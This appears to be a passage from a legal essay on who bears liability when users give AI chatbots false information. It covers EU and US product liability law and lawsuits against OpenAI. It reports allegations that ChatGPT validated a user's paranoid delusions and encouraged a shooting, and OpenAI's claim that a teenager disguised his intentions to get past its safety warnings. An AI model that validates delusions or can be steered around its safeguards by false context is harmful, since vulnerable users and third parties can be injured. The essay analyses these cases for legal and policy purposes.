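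European Union countries have until 9 December 2026 to put a new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) into national law. The directive expressly covers software and will apply to products that reach the market after that date. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused them damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

Under the Directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. A court must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use, and the preamble extends this to misuse that is "not unreasonable under the circumstances". Its examples are a machine operator who loses concentration and the predictable behaviour of children. A lie to get a drug is certainly foreseeable, but it is harder to argue that such a lie is "not unreasonable", so European courts will probably disagree about some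 of these cases.

If a defect and the injured person's own fault both contributed to the damage, a court may reduce the compensation or refuse it. A court could therefore find a sildenafil chatbot defective because it never asked about nitrates, and still award the man less because he hid that he was taking them. The manufacturer can't use its terms of service to exclude or limit its liability to the injured person, because the Directive forbids such terms.

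By contrast, a third party's conduct does not reduce what the manufacturer owes. Suppose the man orders the sildenafil for a friend with angina and answers the questions as if the drug were for him. If the friend collapses and the chatbot was defective, the man's lie doesn't reduce the friend's claim against the manufacturer, though the friend's own carelessness might.

A pharmacy that sells a chatbot's service under its own name could count as the manufacturer if it presents the software as its own product. The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm and some damage to property and data, but not purely financial losses, so a taxpayer who lies to a chatbot about his income and pays a penalty has no claim under it.

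The EU's AI Act sets out what companies must do before anyone gets hurt. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems, including those used to triage emergency patients, must assess the risks of such misuse as well as of normal use. The developer of a triage system would therefore find it hard to leave patients who exaggerate to be seen sooner out of that assessment.

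These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Even then, they will not cover many general-purpose chatbots, because those will not count as high-risk. The Act does not give injured users a right to compensation, but a court applying the Product Liability Directive can consider whether a product met mandatory safety requirements.

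In the United States, product liability is mostly state law, and courts are still deciding how it applies to AI. K&L Gates' *AI Product Liability* (2026) describes early cases that test whether a consumer AI application is a product or a service, and whether plaintiffs can present the harm as a design defect, an inadequate warning or a foreseeable misuse. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026) reports that one court has treated a chatbot as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas or expression.

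That distinction matters for false accounts. A complaint that a chatbot gave a liar one bad answer is close to a complaint about its words, but a complaint that it never asks about nitrates, or ignores a contradiction in the user's messages, is about how it works for everyone.

California's rules matter most now, because many of the suits against OpenAI are there. Under the state's standard jury instructions, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the company could not reasonably have foreseen it and it should count as the sole cause of the harm. For lesser misuse, a jury can reduce the damages by the user's share of the fault, as the state's Supreme Court decided in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Since January 2026, California has barred companies from arguing in their defence that an AI system acted autonomously. They can still dispute foreseeability, causation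 and other people's share of the fault.

### The misuse defence in Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had allegedly told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. The complaint in *Raine v. OpenAI* makes seven claims, including design defect, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death. According to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), the central theory is that ChatGPT did not perform as safely as an ordinary customer would expect.

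OpenAI answered in November 2025. It called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it, and its lawyers said the chatbot had told Adam to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations* lists the rules it relied on, which forbid minors to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission and anyone to use it for self-harm or to bypass its safety measures. TechSpot reports that OpenAI also cited a clause against relying on ChatGPT's output as the only source of truth.

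Part of this defence is that Adam gave a false purpose for his questions. OpenAI's lawyers argued that he repeatedly disguised his intentions to get past the chatbot's warnings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the filing "disturbing" in a statement quoted by Metz, who covered the case for Bloomberg. Edelson objected that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

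The false purpose would be a stronger defence if the company had no other information. But OpenAI's systems had marked 377 of the messages as self-harm content, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI also points out that Adam told the chatbot about years of recurring suicidal thoughts. This helps the company argue that the causes of his death lay elsewhere, but it weakens the argument that he hid his intentions, because his statements to the chatbot contradicted the harmless purpose. The Kentucky judges described a similar situation, in which the nurse's form was in the chart.

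The 100 referrals to help also matter. A jury might find that the warnings were adequate and that nothing more would have changed the outcome, or that a system detecting danger so often should do more than repeat a warning. Both sides' accounts are still allegations.

The case has moved slowly, and there seems to be no ruling yet on the misuse defence. In February, a judge ordered that *Raine* and eleven other cases proceed together, and paused them until a trial judge took over (*ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, San Francisco Superior Court, 2026). OpenAI had supported this and the Raines had opposed it. By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more (Swift, *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward*, 2026). In August, Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco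 judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The proceeding was still running in the autumn.

### What developers tell their models

Anthropic wrote in the constitution it published for its model Claude in January 2026 that a user who gives false context to get help takes on part of the responsibility for any resulting harm. The company also asks Claude to imagine everyone who might plausibly send the same message and to choose the reply that would work best as a policy for all of them. Claude should refuse some requests even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer, because the potential harm is so great, but it can answer requests that could do little harm even if most senders mean badly.

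The policy view is more useful for the sildenafil seller because it concerns what to reply before anyone knows who is lying, whereas shifting responsibility concerns blame after the harm has happened. The model is in effect writing one reply to every man who denies using nitrates, so that reply should include the warning.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, starts from an assumption of good intentions. In one of its early examples, the model should not give shoplifting tips to someone who wants to steal, but it can tell a shopkeeper which methods to look out for. A thief could get much the same information by pretending to own a shop. OpenAI classed this as human misuse rather than misbehaviour by the AI, and left it to its usage policies, which let it act against the user's account.

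That is sensible for shoplifting, where the information is widely available and a refusal would insult honest shopkeepers. It works less well when the liar is the one at risk. If a man hides that he takes nitrates and then collapses, closing his account doesn't help him. In December 2025, OpenAI added more protective principles for users under 18, under which the model should put their safety first even when this conflicts with other goals.

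Neither document is law, and a developer can't reduce its legal liability by writing that users share the blame. The documents may even help plaintiffs, because a company that instructs its model to account for users who might lie will struggle to convince a court that it couldn't have foreseen a lie.

### Whether liars should bear their own losses

There is a good case that designers should plan for users to lie. Most adults in Levy and colleagues' surveys had withheld relevant information from a clinician, and the motives are well known. A company that sells a drug through a form knows that some customers will tick the wrong box. It can change the form for everyone, whereas each customer decides only once and often underestimates the danger. By this argument, relying on patients to be honest is a weakness in the seller's system and doesn't excuse the seller.

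The opposing argument is that making companies responsible for every lie would be unfair, because it would mostly punish people who tell the truth. On this view, an adult who reads a clear warning and lies anyway has chosen the risk, and if he recovers his losses, somebody else has to pay. The seller will raise prices to cover the bill, or demand documents that honest customers without a GP don't have.

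A well-known test in American courts for how much care is enough comes from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose and sank. Judge Learned Hand proposed that an owner is negligent if he skips a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. This is the same comparison as q × L > c, the rule for deciding when to check an answer. A seller that skips a search that costs 1 per customer and would save an average of 6.1 fails Hand's test, even though the injured man lied.

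Someone who thinks that liars deserve less protection could give their losses a lower weight, w, so that the search is worthwhile only if

w × q × L > c.

The seller should run the search even if the liars' losses count for nothing. With the same invented numbers, the two men in the earlier example who honestly overlooked their spray make the search worth about 2 per customer on their own (2/988 × 1,000), which is twice its cost. Without those two men, the search would still be worthwhile unless a liar's loss counted for less than about a sixth of an honest customer's (1/6.1).

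The fairness argument is much stronger on who should pay. A court can hold that the seller should have searched and still make the man bear a large part of his own loss. Comparative negligence and the European Directive both allow this, and it seems better than making either side bear the whole loss. But if the seller had searched the records, found nothing, explained the danger and asked a clear question, the man should bear all of it.

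Making liars bear their losses probably doesn't deter many lies. The man already risks a life-threatening fall in blood pressure, and if that doesn't stop him, the risk of losing a later claim for damages is unlikely to. Holding the seller partly liable should have more effect, because companies respond to repeated costs and can quickly correct a bad form.

### Third parties and children

The arguments for leaving a loss with the liar don't apply to someone who didn't lie. If a patient exaggerates their symptoms and takes the last urgent appointment, the person who has to wait didn't choose the risk or gain from it. The liar is to blame, but the clinic may be too if it let one unchecked answer decide who gets treatment.

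A general chatbot developer's duty to strangers is less clear. A woman is suing OpenAI over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged it. OpenAI replied that it could not have known what the shooter planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is strong if his messages looked innocent, but it becomes weaker the more they revealed his plan.

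A false account can also harm a third party when the user believes it. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and himself in August 2025 after consulting ChatGPT. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* reports a claim that the chatbot validated his belief that she was spying on him. If he believed this, his messages were honest errors, and a defence that he lied to the chatbot would fail. Both estates have sued. His mother's estate has the simpler case, because OpenAI may argue that Soelberg was partly to blame for his own death but can't argue that she was partly to blame for hers.

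Courts can sometimes protect a third party without deciding whether a user is lying. In April 2026 a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account suspended for several weeks after his former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). The order applies to him regardless of what he types. It works only once someone has identified the danger, and he might get around it by opening another account under a false name.

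Companies have the clearest reason to plan for lies when their users may be children. A child who wants to use a service for adults can enter an earlier year of birth, and companies that ask for one know this. Courts also generally expect less care from a child than from an adult. A rule that minors need a parent's permission therefore offers little protection if the company only asks the minor to confirm having it.

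The Raines asked the court to require age verification for ChatGPT users (Los Angeles Times, 2025). On 14 October 2026, eight American states filed suits accusing OpenAI of, among other things, failing to take proper steps to find out whether its users are children (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). Strict age checks would require every adult to prove their age, even to ask about a rash. A service could reserve these checks for its riskier features and, elsewhere, treat a user as a minor if the conversation suggests it, such as when a 14-year-old who claims to be 30 mentions homework.

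### Dividing the responsibility

Each party should be responsible for the part of the process it controls. The table applies this principle to an adult who gives a false answer and is harmed as a result. It is a proposal, not a statement of any country's law.

| Party | What it controls | When the false answer is a good defence for it |
|---|---|---|
| User | The answer | When it was an honest error, or the question was unclear and the user didn't know the danger |
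| Clinician | Follow-up questions, examination and use of the records | When she asked properly and nothing she had, or should have looked at, contradicted the answer |
| Deployer | The form, the connected records, the checks and the staff who receive flags | When it took every precaution that was worth its cost |
| Developer | How well the model asks questions and notices contradictions, and what it tells deployers about the limits | When the model did this reasonably well, or the deployer ignored clear instructions |

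The deployer will often bear the most responsibility after the user. A developer can train a model to ask about chest-pain medicines, but it can't connect the model to a pharmacy's database, and it may not know that the pharmacy has removed the question to shorten the form. When one company is both developer and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT, it can't pass the responsibility to another company.

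The clinician is the most likely to be blamed unfairly. A pharmacist who approves hundreds of orders a day from a summary is unlikely to discover a lie, but her signature makes her the obvious person to blame. If the deployer gave her no access to the records and only thirty seconds per order, most of her share of the responsibility should move to the deployer. She would still be responsible for ignoring a flag that named the nitrate spray.

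A good record of the conversation would make responsibility easier to decide. Much of the evidence in the Kentucky case was testimony, years later, about what Clark had said at her bedside and whether one sheet of paper was in a chart. A chat log preserves the exact question and answer, and a summary with sources shows which records the model had read. The log could prove that the man lied after a clear warning, or that nobody asked him about a spray. Deployers should keep the log for as long as the patient can sue and protect it like the rest of the patient's medical record.
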